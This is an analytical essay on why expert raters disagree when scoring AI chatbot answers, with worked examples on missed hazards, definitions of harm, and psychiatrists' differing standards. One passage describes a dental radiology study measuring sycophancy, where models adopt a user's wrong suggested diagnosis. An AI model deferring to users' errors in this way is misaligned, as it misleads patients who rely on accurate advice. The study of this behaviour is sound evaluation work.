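Suppose three of the five ibuprofen raters call the answer safe and two call it unsafe. The three don't know about the kidney risk, so each predicts that 10% of raters will say "unsafe". The two who know about it expect many colleagues to miss it, so each predicts 40%. The average prediction is 22%, but 40% actually said "unsafe", so the method picks "unsafe" despite the majority. It works here because people who know about an obscure danger can predict how people who don't will answer, but not vice versa.

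With few raters, false alarms can easily make the method give the wrong answer. If one rater in five wrongly calls a harmless answer unsafe, and everyone makes predictions like those above, the average prediction is 16% (four raters at 10% and one at 40%). The actual share of raters who said "unsafe" is 20%, so the method again picks "unsafe". The proof that the method finds the right answer requires many raters, and expert panels rarely have more than a handful. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) presents a related model that picked nearly the same answers on 490 questions. It also gives each answer a probability, which would at least show when the result is close.

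No study appears to have tried the method with human experts rating AI outputs. In the closest study, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), Ai, Pan and colleagues combined the answers of several AI models on tasks that included choosing between AI responses. They calculated each model's predictions of the others' answers from how the models' answers had matched on other questions. They proved that, in their setting, the method has no advantage over a majority vote on average, but an inverted version did better than the majority vote in their experiments.

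That result doesn't carry over directly to hazards. Ai and colleagues shuffled the answer labels so that no label was more likely than another in advance. With hazards, most raters expect most answers to be safe, and the method relies on that expectation. But for a panel of five, circulating the named hazard is still better than collecting predictions, because it takes about as much effort and the raters can check whether the danger is real.

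## Rubric terms read differently and differing professional standards

Raters who picture the same user and notice the same hazards may still give an answer different scores. One may read "harm" in the rubric as covering only dangerous statements, while another also counts missing warnings. Or they may agree on what the word means but hold different professional standards, which are their views of what good practice requires. Either cause can produce the same set of scores, but defining the term more clearly helps only when raters read it differently.

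### Definitions and standards

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to respond to an eviction notice. The chatbot explains the tenant's rights correctly and suggests seeing a lawyer soon, but doesn't mention that the tenant has only a few days to file a reply with the court. Three lawyers score the answer for accuracy on a 5-point scale. They all know about the deadline and notice that the answer leaves it out. A researcher then asks them to score the answer again under two written definitions of accuracy:

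| Lawyer | Score given | Score if only false statements count | Score if serious omissions count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing lawyer | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Legal aid lawyer | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Litigator | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The housing lawyer and the legal aid lawyer were three points apart only because they defined accuracy differently, and they agree when both use the same definition. The litigator disagrees with both of them when omissions count, because the litigator thinks that, however accuracy is defined, a chatbot does enough by telling the tenant to see a lawyer soon.

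Agreement can also be misleading. All three lawyers give a 5 under the narrow definition only because that definition excludes what they disagree about.

A rubric can go further and impose a standard, for instance by capping any answer without the deadline at 2. The litigator could follow that instruction without agreeing with it. The three scores would then match because they all reflect the rubric author's standard. Matching scores may be what the evaluation needs, but they aren't evidence that lawyers share the standard.

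### Two meanings of harm

The clearest case of raters reading a word differently comes from a study of medical questions in Hausa, a language that tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked five small AI models that run on ordinary computers and one large commercial model about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in both English and Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines.

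The two raters agreed well on most criteria. Kappa was 0.98 for the language of the answer, 0.82 for whether it was suitably cautious and 0.70 for clinical correctness. But kappa was only 0.22 for whether an answer was harmful, although the raters gave the same verdict on 82.8% of answers.

Gabriel and colleagues attribute the low kappa to harm being rare. Rarity does lower kappa, as it did for the two vascular surgeons, but these raters disagreed on 22 answers, compared with the surgeons' two. The published harm rates for the small models, 5% in English and 38% in Hausa, correspond to 3 and 23 of 60 answers each, or 26 in total. If one rater marked those 26 as harmful, a kappa of 0.22 implies that the other marked only about four.

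The raters had been using different definitions of harm, and the rubric allowed both. One looked for harm in what the answer said, so a garbled or evasive reply counted as useless but not harmful. The other looked at the consequences. If a parent asks about a child with malaria who can't drink, and the reply is gibberish instead of advice to go to hospital, the child may die.

The study's findings depend on which rater's reading is used. If only harmful content counts, fewer than one in ten of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, compared with 38% by the other rater's count. Gabriel and colleagues then adopted a rule that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency counts as harm, even if the reply is gibberish, but gibberish in reply to a non-urgent question does not. Under this rule, 25% of the answers were harmful.

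The rule probably doesn't account for every dispute. Only three of the Hausa questions described emergencies, so the small models gave at most 15 answers to them. The rater who counted consequences must therefore have marked some answers to other questions as harmful, which would explain why the rate fell from 38% to 25%. The new rule could plausibly bring the two raters into agreement, but nobody has independently rescored the answers under it, and Gabriel and colleagues state that 0.22 remains the only measure of reliability for harm.

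For a decision about releasing a chatbot to the public, a definition that counts consequences seems better, because a user in an emergency suffers whether the answer is dangerous or just unusable. A study of how often models give dangerous advice could reasonably count content alone. In both cases, the definition belongs in the rubric before scoring starts. An easy way to find such problems early is to give raters a few practice answers that would get different scores under the likely readings, such as a garbled reply to an emergency.

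### Disputes over synonyms

Even a narrow question such as "is this diagnosis correct?" can depend on words. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five AI models 200 dental cases, sometimes with a suggestion that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. They wanted to know how often the models were right and how often they adopted the user's wrong suggestion, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Two raters independently coded a sample of the answers:

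| Question | Answers or pairs coded | Disputes | Disputes over terminology | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diagnosis correct? | 600 | 26 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Did the model adopt the wrong suggestion? | 400 | 26 | 18 | 0.86 |

Most disputes were over whether two terms meant the same thing. For example, "odontogenic keratocyst" and "keratocystic odontogenic tumour" are two names for the same jaw lesion, though this pair is not from the study. Without the terminology disputes, agreement would have been 99.0% instead of 95.7% on correctness, and 98.0% instead of 93.5% on sycophancy.

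Geduk and colleagues had already decided to treat synonyms as equivalent when they compiled the answer key. But this rule leaves raters to decide which terms are synonyms, so a list of accepted terms for each case would help more. Near-synonyms are harder to judge. If an answer names a broader family of lesions than the answer key does, whether it is close enough depends on how precise a diagnosis ought to be, which is a question of professional standards.

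### Written descriptions of each level

Researchers often try to prevent these problems with anchors, which are written descriptions of what each level of a scale means. Fox and colleagues needed facts graded as critical, supporting or peripheral, based on how much it would matter if a clinical note left them out. Two AI models that graded without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18, while two models that used a written rubric reached 0.66.

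The two pairs of models also differed in their model families and the facts they graded. The pair without the rubric came from one family and graded 171 facts, while the pair with it came from two families and graded 683. Models from different families would probably agree less, other things being equal, so the change of models may have hidden some of the rubric's benefit. The change of facts could have raised or lowered kappa.

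The rubric also made the grades more severe. When Fox and colleagues compared one model family's grades with and without it, kappa was only 0.39. So the rubric changed what the models graded as serious as well as how closely they agreed, much as a dictated standard would.

There is less evidence on people. Two clinicians used the same rubric to grade 32 findings from a related study, each grading different findings. They matched the existing grades on 25 and were one level away on the other seven. One tended to grade higher than the existing grades and the other lower. Because they graded different findings, the result doesn't measure how well they agree with each other. A direct test would have experts score the same items, with a randomly chosen half of the experts using anchors.

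Raters are bad at judging whether they share a definition. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), eight experts rated AI responses against principles of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. They were most confident about "validation" (roughly, acknowledging a person's feelings) and agreed least on it. The researchers concluded that the term needed a more precise definition. Asking the raters whether the rubric was clear would not have revealed the problem, since each may have had a clear but different idea of validation.

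Borgohain and Mariathas found that evaluative wording in HealthBench criteria, such as "appropriate", had only a small effect on how often physicians disagreed. They may have underestimated the effect, because they used AI models to classify which criteria were evaluative, and the models agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.43). Misclassified criteria would make any real effect look smaller.

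### Scoring one sentence at a time

Applying a criterion to a smaller piece of text can also make it more definite. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, a third written by physicians and the rest by two AI models. Three physicians rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, on whether it was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. The researchers also turned the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

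| Criterion | Kappa for whole answers | Kappa for single sentences | Kappa for the combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating individual sentences improved agreement on correctness but greatly reduced agreement on relevance, probably because a rater can check a single claim about a drug against medical knowledge, while a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks stayed low. When an answer leaves out a warning, raters have no sentence to mark, and they still have to decide which warnings the answer needed. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks, which would at least establish the necessary warnings in advance.

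The gain on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories alone and so doesn't fall when nearly all ratings are the same. Between 93% and 99% of answers were correct by the combined verdict, so the physicians saw few sentences likely to cause disagreement.

The human physicians' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality, since the physicians' answers were shorter than the AI models'. Some raters may also have taken "correct" to include "complete", as the legal aid lawyer did. In either case, the whole-answer score partly reflected something other than correctness.

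Rating six sentences of an answer also took longer than rating the whole answer, averaging 460 seconds compared with 239. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about half the time. This method is reasonable for correctness, but relevance is better judged on the whole answer.

### Three psychiatrists and their standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of mental health chatbots by Jafari and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on differing standards. The team wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or addiction, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. Four AI models each answered 90 prompts. Three psychiatrists scored every answer with the full rubric on screen.

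The psychiatrists had prepared carefully. In a 90-minute session they went through the scales, discussed what each level meant, scored practice answers and talked over their differences. They still agreed poorly. This table gives the single-rater ICC and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Criterion | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
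| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The mean absolute deviation was only about half a point, and the narrow range of the harm scores lowers their coefficients. The deviations for different types of risk all lie within 0.14 points of one another. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their figures disagreement was marginally higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

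After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and generally scored an answer well if it avoided active harm, even if it offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat for good. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

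Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate but incompatible philosophies, and that neither averaging nor better measurement will reconcile them. They also doubt that discussion would help. Their best evidence is the boundaries criterion, where they describe the conflict as irreducible.

### Testing the boundaries criterion

The boundaries criterion combines several requirements. A score of 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted.

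An answer that never mentions being an AI, makes no diagnosis and tells the user to see a professional doesn't match the description of any level. It lacks a disclaimer, like an answer at level 2, but refers the user to a professional, like an answer at level 4. A rater has to decide whether the missing disclaimer or the referral matters more.

Raters A and C seem to have used different standards for a high grade. Rater C told the interviewers that an answer earned one only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, which surprised Rater C, who gave nearly every answer a 2. Rater A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, as we would expect if most answers made a sensible referral without reminding the user that they came from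 an AI and not a professional.

Splitting the criterion might therefore remove much of the gap:

- Does the answer state that it comes from an AI and not a professional?
- Does it recommend professional help if the user's situation calls for it?
- Does it avoid diagnosing the user or prescribing treatment?

Raters A and C would probably almost always agree on the role statement, because they would only have to check whether the answer contains one. They might still differ on when a user needs professional help, but there is no sign in the interviews that this was their main disagreement.

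They would also still disagree about whether a chatbot should state its role in every such conversation. Jafari and colleagues are right that this is a disagreement about values. But the people running the evaluation can answer the question once, with reasons, instead of having the psychiatrists answer it implicitly 360 times. The rubric arguably settled it already by requiring a role statement for a score of 4. Rater C applied that requirement literally, while Rater A either read it loosely or set it aside.

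The psychiatrists never scored the parts separately, so nobody knows how much of the gap would disappear if they had. Jafari and colleagues have released the answers and ratings, which would allow a partial check. If Rater C applied the role statement literally, most answers they scored 3 or higher should contain one, and most they scored 2 should not.

Better wording on this criterion wouldn't resolve the disagreement across the whole study. Empathy has a similar problem, since it combines warmth with freedom from stigma and bias, but even correctness, a fairly plain criterion, had an ICC of only 0.20. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from Rater A's general leniency, since Rater A gave the highest average on all six criteria other than harm. Missing context may also contribute, as Rater B remarked that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same answer. Individual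 raters may also be inconsistent, but the study can't measure this because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once.

### A harm scale read backwards

The paper also misreads Rater C's harm scores. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm on the severity scale and no harmful content on the likelihood scale, but the paper's discussion of the results treats high scores as meaning more harm. It concludes that Rater C, who averaged 4.73 and 4.78, saw the answers as both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other psychiatrists did, and presents this as evidence of a coherent outlook.

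Of the three psychiatrists, Rater C saw the answers as least dangerous by the rubric's definitions, but was the strictest on most other criteria. A rater can consistently find an answer both harmless and inadequate, but that outlook differs from the one the paper describes. Rater B, whose outlook the paper associates with engagement, was the strictest on harm, rather than Rater A, who put safety first.

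Rater C seems unlikely to have read the scale backwards, because the descriptions were on screen. A reversed 5 for severity would also mean that death or irreversible harm was likely, and Rater C would have had to think that of most of the answers.

The error affects the argument more than the coefficients. Jafari and colleagues calculated the ICCs from the scores themselves, so the ICCs don't depend on how anyone interprets a 5. The overall averages also make sense only if a high score is good on every criterion. But the paper ruled out measurement error partly because Rater C's outlook seemed coherent, and the scores don't support that coherence as the paper describes it.

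The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Rater B, 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C. Jafari and colleagues also take this as a sign that the psychiatrists understood the criteria differently, but there is a simpler explanation. Rater C's boundaries scores barely vary, so they can't correlate strongly with any other scores unless the few exceptions happen to match differences in those scores.

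The interviews remain good evidence that the psychiatrists hold different views, but they are weaker evidence that those views caused the scores, because the psychiatrists explained their scores only afterwards and only one psychiatrist held each outlook. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before scoring, which would also allow a proper test with several psychiatrists for each outlook. If outlooks cause the scores, psychiatrists who share one should agree with one another more than with the rest.

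Other panels have agreed much more about AI therapy, at least on a simpler question. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three licensed clinicians rated 267 responses on seven dimensions, and their ratings fell on the same side of the line between adequate and inadequate 96% of the time. The paper also reports 100% majority agreement, which is meaningless because three raters choosing between two options always produce a majority. The 96% isn't corrected for chance and would be easy to reach if nearly all the responses were adequate. Still, clinicians with different outlooks may agree on which answers are acceptable while disagreeing about how good they are.

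Experts may also disagree about which acceptable answer is best. The eight experts who rated validation also chose between responses that followed different therapeutic principles, without knowing which response followed which. Their agreement was close to chance, which could mean that they had different ideas of good therapy. It could equally mean that the responses were about as good as each other, in which case experts with identical standards would also have chosen more or less at random.

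### Differences between specialties

If professional standards come from training and experience, raters from different specialties should score the same outputs differently. Surprisingly few studies have tested this.

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians split more often on cases from some specialties than from others, using an AI model's sorting of the cases by topic. For example, physicians split on 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 20.8% of family medicine cases. None of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, although an overall test did detect some variation. Because the specialties describe the cases and not the physicians, these results don't show whether a surgeon and a psychiatrist would score the same answer alike.

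Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians graded differently within their own specialty, and found no effect. But HealthBench doesn't identify its physicians' specialties, so the researchers guessed each one from the topic that physician graded most, which made up only 42% of the physician's cases on average. Many of the guesses were probably wrong, and the researchers warn that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

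The most direct comparison comes from De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*. Twelve physicians scored answers to 25 common questions about inflammatory bowel disease, some by ChatGPT and some by specialists. Six of the raters specialised in the disease, and the other six were gastroenterologists who didn't. The specialists gave higher scores, with an average of 4.32 out of 5 compared with 3.95, and were more generous on all four criteria:

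| Criterion | Bowel disease specialists | Other gastroenterologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.44 | 3.96 |
| Reliability | 4.05 | 3.40 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.50 | 4.21 |
| Actionability | 4.52 | 4.18 |

The paper's discussion section states the opposite, that specialists were more critical and non-specialists often gave higher scores. The discussion is probably wrong, because the abstract, the results and the table of scores all agree with one another. A reader of the discussion alone would get the familiar idea that specialists are harder to please.

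The difference is also less certain than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests. That test seems to treat every score as independent, but the scores came from only 12 people, some of whom may be more lenient than others. If physicians' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about the same as among the three psychiatrists, the gap between two groups of six would have a standard error of 0.17 (0.3 × √(2 ÷ 6)). The observed gap of 0.37 is about twice that, so it is suggestive but could be due to who happened to be in each group.

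Other studies give little support to a general rule that specialists are stricter or more lenient. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) found that internal medicine cases received lower validity ratings than most. The paper suggests that the reviewers, mostly internists, may have been stricter about their own field, but this doesn't explain why neurology and dermatology cases received equally low ratings. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, few characteristics of the raters affected how they scored therapy messages. Five raters who weren't currently practising favoured AI-written messages slightly more, but with so few people and several characteristics tested, this could easily be chance.

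Experience may affect how many errors raters report without changing which answer they prefer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience, apparently one person at each, compared 70 pairs of answers to real questions about medicines. One answer in each pair came from a physician and the other from a chatbot:

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with factual errors | Physician answers with factual errors | Pairs in which the physician's answer was better |
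|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% |

The evaluators almost always agreed on which answer was better (alpha 0.94) but much less on which answers contained errors (alpha 0.49). The expert reported the most errors, but the beginner reported more in the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did, so reported errors didn't rise steadily with experience. The expert may have noticed errors the others missed or had a stricter idea of what counts as an error. With only one person at each level, the effect of experience can't be separated from individual habits.

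These comparisons all come from medicine and focus mainly on average scores, which could miss the differences that matter most. A kidney specialist may be no stricter than a surgeon overall but much stricter about answers that put the kidneys at risk. If surgeons are stricter about wounds by a similar amount, the two specialties could have the same average and still disagree sharply on particular answers.

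A better study would recruit several raters from each specialty, have all of them score the same outputs, and include, for each specialty, some outputs whose main risk falls within it. It could then test whether raters from one specialty agree with one another more than with other raters, especially on risks in their own field. Groups of six would be rather small, and increasing them to 20 would reduce the standard error in the earlier calculation from 0.17 to about 0.09.

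Some evaluations avoid the question by matching raters to topics, as *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) did. This makes sense when the aim is an informed verdict on each answer, but raters who share a specialty may also miss the same problems, and their agreement can't show whether other specialists would accept the answer.

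## Finding the cause of disagreement on a particular item

The scores for one item rarely reveal why the raters disagree, but researchers can often find out by going back to the raters in this order:

1. Check the recorded scores and the material that each rater saw.
2. Choose the items to follow up.
3. Collect written reasons before the raters talk to one another.
4. Circulate any hazard that a rater named, and have everyone score the item again.
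5. State the missing fact, and collect new scores.
6. Define the disputed term, and collect new scores.
7. Work out whether the remaining gap comes from leniency, inconsistency or differing professional standards.

No study appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI outputs, but there is research on most of its parts.

### Ruling out recording faults

Some disagreements come from clerical errors. A rater may have opened the wrong file, entered scores in the wrong column or read a scale backwards, as Jafari and colleagues did when interpreting their own harm scores. If a rater praised an answer in the comments but gave it a 1, it is worth asking whether they meant a 5.

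Raters may also disagree because they read different text. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared an AI grader's judgements of AI solutions to maths problems with those of human reviewers, who were native speakers of eleven languages. The reviewers and the grader disagreed about whether the final answer was right in only four of 178 cases, all involving text that had been cut short. In two of those cases, the reviewer's copy ended before the answer.

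A fault in the question itself is harder to spot. One problem asks what percentage of two owners' puppies have spots. The English version says that all of one owner's puppies do, which makes the answer 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit that statement, so their text supports an answer of 11%. In 27 of 32 solutions, the AI grader blamed the model for noticing a detail and then dropping it, while native speakers did so in 4 solutions in one round of review and 8 in another. Beesetty found the fault by splitting the disagreement by language and reading the items where it was greatest. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed it because the numbers were intact.

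Raters may also disagree because the same item is displayed differently on their screens. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues recorded three technologists discussing how to sort brain-wave recordings into sleep stages. Different scale settings on their screens were one of the two most common causes of dispute. Similarly, one rater of a chatbot's answer might see a properly laid out table where another sees a jumble of symbols.

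### Choosing which items to follow up

Which disputed items to follow up depends on the purpose. To decide whether a chatbot is safe to release, researchers should start with items where one low score, if correct, would change the decision. To estimate how common each cause of disagreement is, they need a random sample of the disputed items, because disagreement on the items with the widest spread of scores may have different causes from the rest. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate: if 12 of 40 sampled disputes come from missing context, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

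In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one human rater had contradicted seven unanimous AI graders, along with 15 control cases. The physician identified six features of the answers that seemed to cause disagreement, but couldn't always find a cause. Choosing items this way takes little effort, but it finds items on which people disagree with AI graders, which may not be the ones on which experts disagree with one another.

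A few items on which the raters agreed are also worth following up. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared AI graders with clinicians. When both judged a medical answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the user's abdomen, while the AI grader wanted warnings about complications such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Two experts who both score an answer 2 could likewise have found different hazards, and each might lower their score after learning about the other's.

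### Written reasons

Each rater should write down which faults they found and where, what kind of user they pictured, how they understood the criterion, and what would have changed their score. Ideally, they do this when they give their first scores, before they talk to one another.

Raters' reasons for their labels can help separate mistakes from settled opinions. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it.

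The annotators failed to endorse about 11% of their own reasons. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label was no longer supported by anyone who had chosen it. Removing these labels and reasons raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but that increase is partly automatic, because deleting reasons that other annotators reject usually raises agreement.

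The same method should work with experts. If a rater no longer accepts their own reason a month later, the original score was probably a mistake or a passing judgement. But the annotators also saw everyone else's reasons, so some may have been persuaded by those. Showing raters their own reasons first would distinguish persuasion from an original mistake or passing judgement.

### Changing one thing at a time

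The raters' reasons suggest a cause, which researchers can test with a new round of scoring. They keep the AI answer the same and add one piece of information. As in the earlier experiments, they also need control items that raters score again with nothing added.

| Cause | Sign in the scores | Sign in the reasons | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording fault | One rater's scores run opposite to the others', or one batch looks odd | The comments don't fit the score | Check the original form and the text the rater saw |
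| Missed hazard | A few low scores among high ones | High scorers never mention the hazard | Circulate the hazard; high scores fall |
| Missing context | Scores may form clusters | Raters describe different users | State the fact; scores converge for each user |
| Term read differently | The same raters split repeatedly on one criterion | Raters name the same fault, but only some count it | Define the term; scores converge |
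| Leniency difference | One rater is higher or lower on nearly everything | Similar reasons, different scores | Subtract each rater's average difference from the panel; the gap closes |
| Within-rater inconsistency | No pattern across items | Reasons are vague, or the rater later rejects them | Hide repeat items among new ones; the rater's own scores differ |
| Differing professional standards | The gap recurs on one kind of item | Raters accept the same facts and definition but want different things from a good answer | The gap survives the other tests and recurs on similar items |

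The signs in the scores are only hints, and disagreement on a single item can have several causes. A rater may also be lenient on only one criterion. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), one of four raters scored clearly higher than the others on one outcome but in the middle of the group on another.

Beesetty's study shows how much a definition can matter. The native speakers and the AI grader agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer came from noticing a detail and then dropping it (0.09). A second group of native speakers judged the same solutions and agreed fairly well with the first (0.66, leaving aside 21 solutions that the second group found unclear), which suggests that the category was not too vague to use.

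Beesetty then gave the same AI model the instructions the native speakers had used. Its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the disagreement had come from the instructions. The new instructions had a narrower definition, a worked example and a simple yes-or-no question, among other changes. Because these all changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

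It can be hard to tell whether a rater misread a definition or applied a different standard. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists labelled 50 cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. One matched the reference labels on all 50 cases and the other on 34. Nine of their 16 disagreements were on the ten cases with the reference label "lacking enough information". The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice.

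A simple test would be to ask the second oncologist to label each case twice, first by the written definition and then by their own practice. If only the first label matched the reference, the oncologist would have understood the definition but disagreed with it.

### The ibuprofen example worked through

In this version of the invented example, the first scores are the same, but all three doctors who gave high scores missed the drug interaction, including the emergency doctor, who had noticed it in the earlier version.

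| Rater | First score | Interaction circulated | Patient is 78 with weak kidneys | Patient is 35 with healthy kidneys, taking a single dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Emergency doctor | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Kidney specialist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pharmacist | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Spread** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average gap between pairs** | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

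The researchers confirm that all the raters read the same answer and took 5 to mean no foreseeable harm. In their written reasons, the three high scorers discuss only the dose, while the kidney specialist and the pharmacist both mention the missing warning, which suggests that the high scorers missed a hazard. When the researchers tell all the raters about it, the high scorers each lower their score by two points and write that they hadn't considered the kidneys. The spread halves, and the average gap between raters falls from 2.0 points to 0.8.

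The drop also shows that all five raters count omissions as harmful, so there is no need to define "harm". A rater who counted only false statements would have had no reason to lower a score because of a missing warning. The raters may still differ on what separates a 2 from a 3.

Next, the researchers describe the patient. For the 35-year-old, every rater's score is exactly one point higher than after the interaction was circulated, so the gaps between raters are unchanged. For the 78-year-old, four raters lower their scores by one point. The spread narrows to one point only because the kidney specialist's score is already at the bottom of the scale and can't drop with the others.

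Describing the patient therefore removed no real disagreement, and the raters had probably all pictured a patient somewhere between these two. The description still greatly affects the right score, since the mean is 1.2 for the older patient and 3.0 for the younger one. The two patients differ in age, kidney function and dose, so the researchers would need more versions to learn which of these matters most.

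The surgeon still scores a point above the three middle raters, and the kidney specialist scores a point below them except where they already gave the lowest possible score. The pattern recurs, so inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, though raters who remember their earlier scores would tend to repeat them. The researchers therefore look at how both raters scored the rest of the study. Suppose the surgeon scores about a point above the panel on nearly everything, while the kidney specialist is stricter only on answers that involve the kidneys. Then the surgeon's extra point reflects general leniency, which the researchers can adjust for.

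The kidney specialist's lower score more likely reflects a professional standard. Suppose the specialist writes that a chatbot should never give an ibuprofen dose to someone on these drugs without asking about their kidneys, while the others think a clear warning is enough. The raters now agree on the facts and on what the rubric means, so more rounds of scoring are unlikely to bring their scores closer.

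### Why the order of the tests matters

Suppose the researchers had described the 78-year-old before mentioning the interaction. On reading "weak kidneys", the family doctor and the emergency doctor might have remembered the danger while the surgeon did not, and the scores would have been 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1. Telling the raters about the interaction would then have lowered the surgeon's score to 2.

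The final scores are the same in either order, and the average gap falls by 1.6 points in total. But the share of that drop attributed to the missed hazard depends on the order. It is three quarters (1.2 points) when the researchers circulate the hazard first, and half (0.8 points) when they describe the patient first.

Beesetty's AI grader looked for several kinds of reasoning failure in each wrong solution, and about half the failures showed evidence of more than one kind. The analysis assigned each failure to the first kind that fitted. The share assigned to the noticed-then-dropped kind ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the kinds were checked. Researchers who give each disputed item a single cause will have the same problem, so it is better to record every cause supported by evidence. With enough items, they can also check the causes in one order for a random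 half and in another order for the rest.

Circulating hazards first is a sensible default because the other steps tend to reveal them. For instance, telling raters that "harm" includes missing warnings encourages them to look for some. The description of a hazard can also hint at who the patient is, so the circulated text should say that the drugs can injure the kidneys but not that older people are most at risk. Hidden repeat ratings have to come before any of these steps because raters can't deliberately forget a hazard they have learned about.

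### When raters conform

Scores can also converge because raters give way to one another. The three sleep technologists discussed 30 disputed cases face to face and reached a unanimous decision on all of them, although they were free to declare a case irresolvable. Two technologists' original labels agreed fairly well with the final decisions (kappa 0.63 and 0.50), but the third's matched them no better than chance (0.02).

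The third technologist may have been wrong about these cases, but it is at least as plausible that this person gave way in discussion. Across all 1,920 cases in the study, the third technologist agreed with the majority about as well as the other two did, so there is no sign of a generally weaker rater.

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues also began with face-to-face sessions. They noticed that discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant expert or the one who seemed most experienced, so they moved the process online and hid the experts' names and backgrounds. The experts could still see how many colleagues had chosen each option, so some pressure to conform remained.

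Circulating a description of the hazard without raters' names or scores avoids most of the pressure to conform, but raters should also be free to keep their scores and should explain any change. Their explanations help distinguish raters who had missed the hazard ("I hadn't thought of the kidneys") from those who are conforming ("happy to go with the others").

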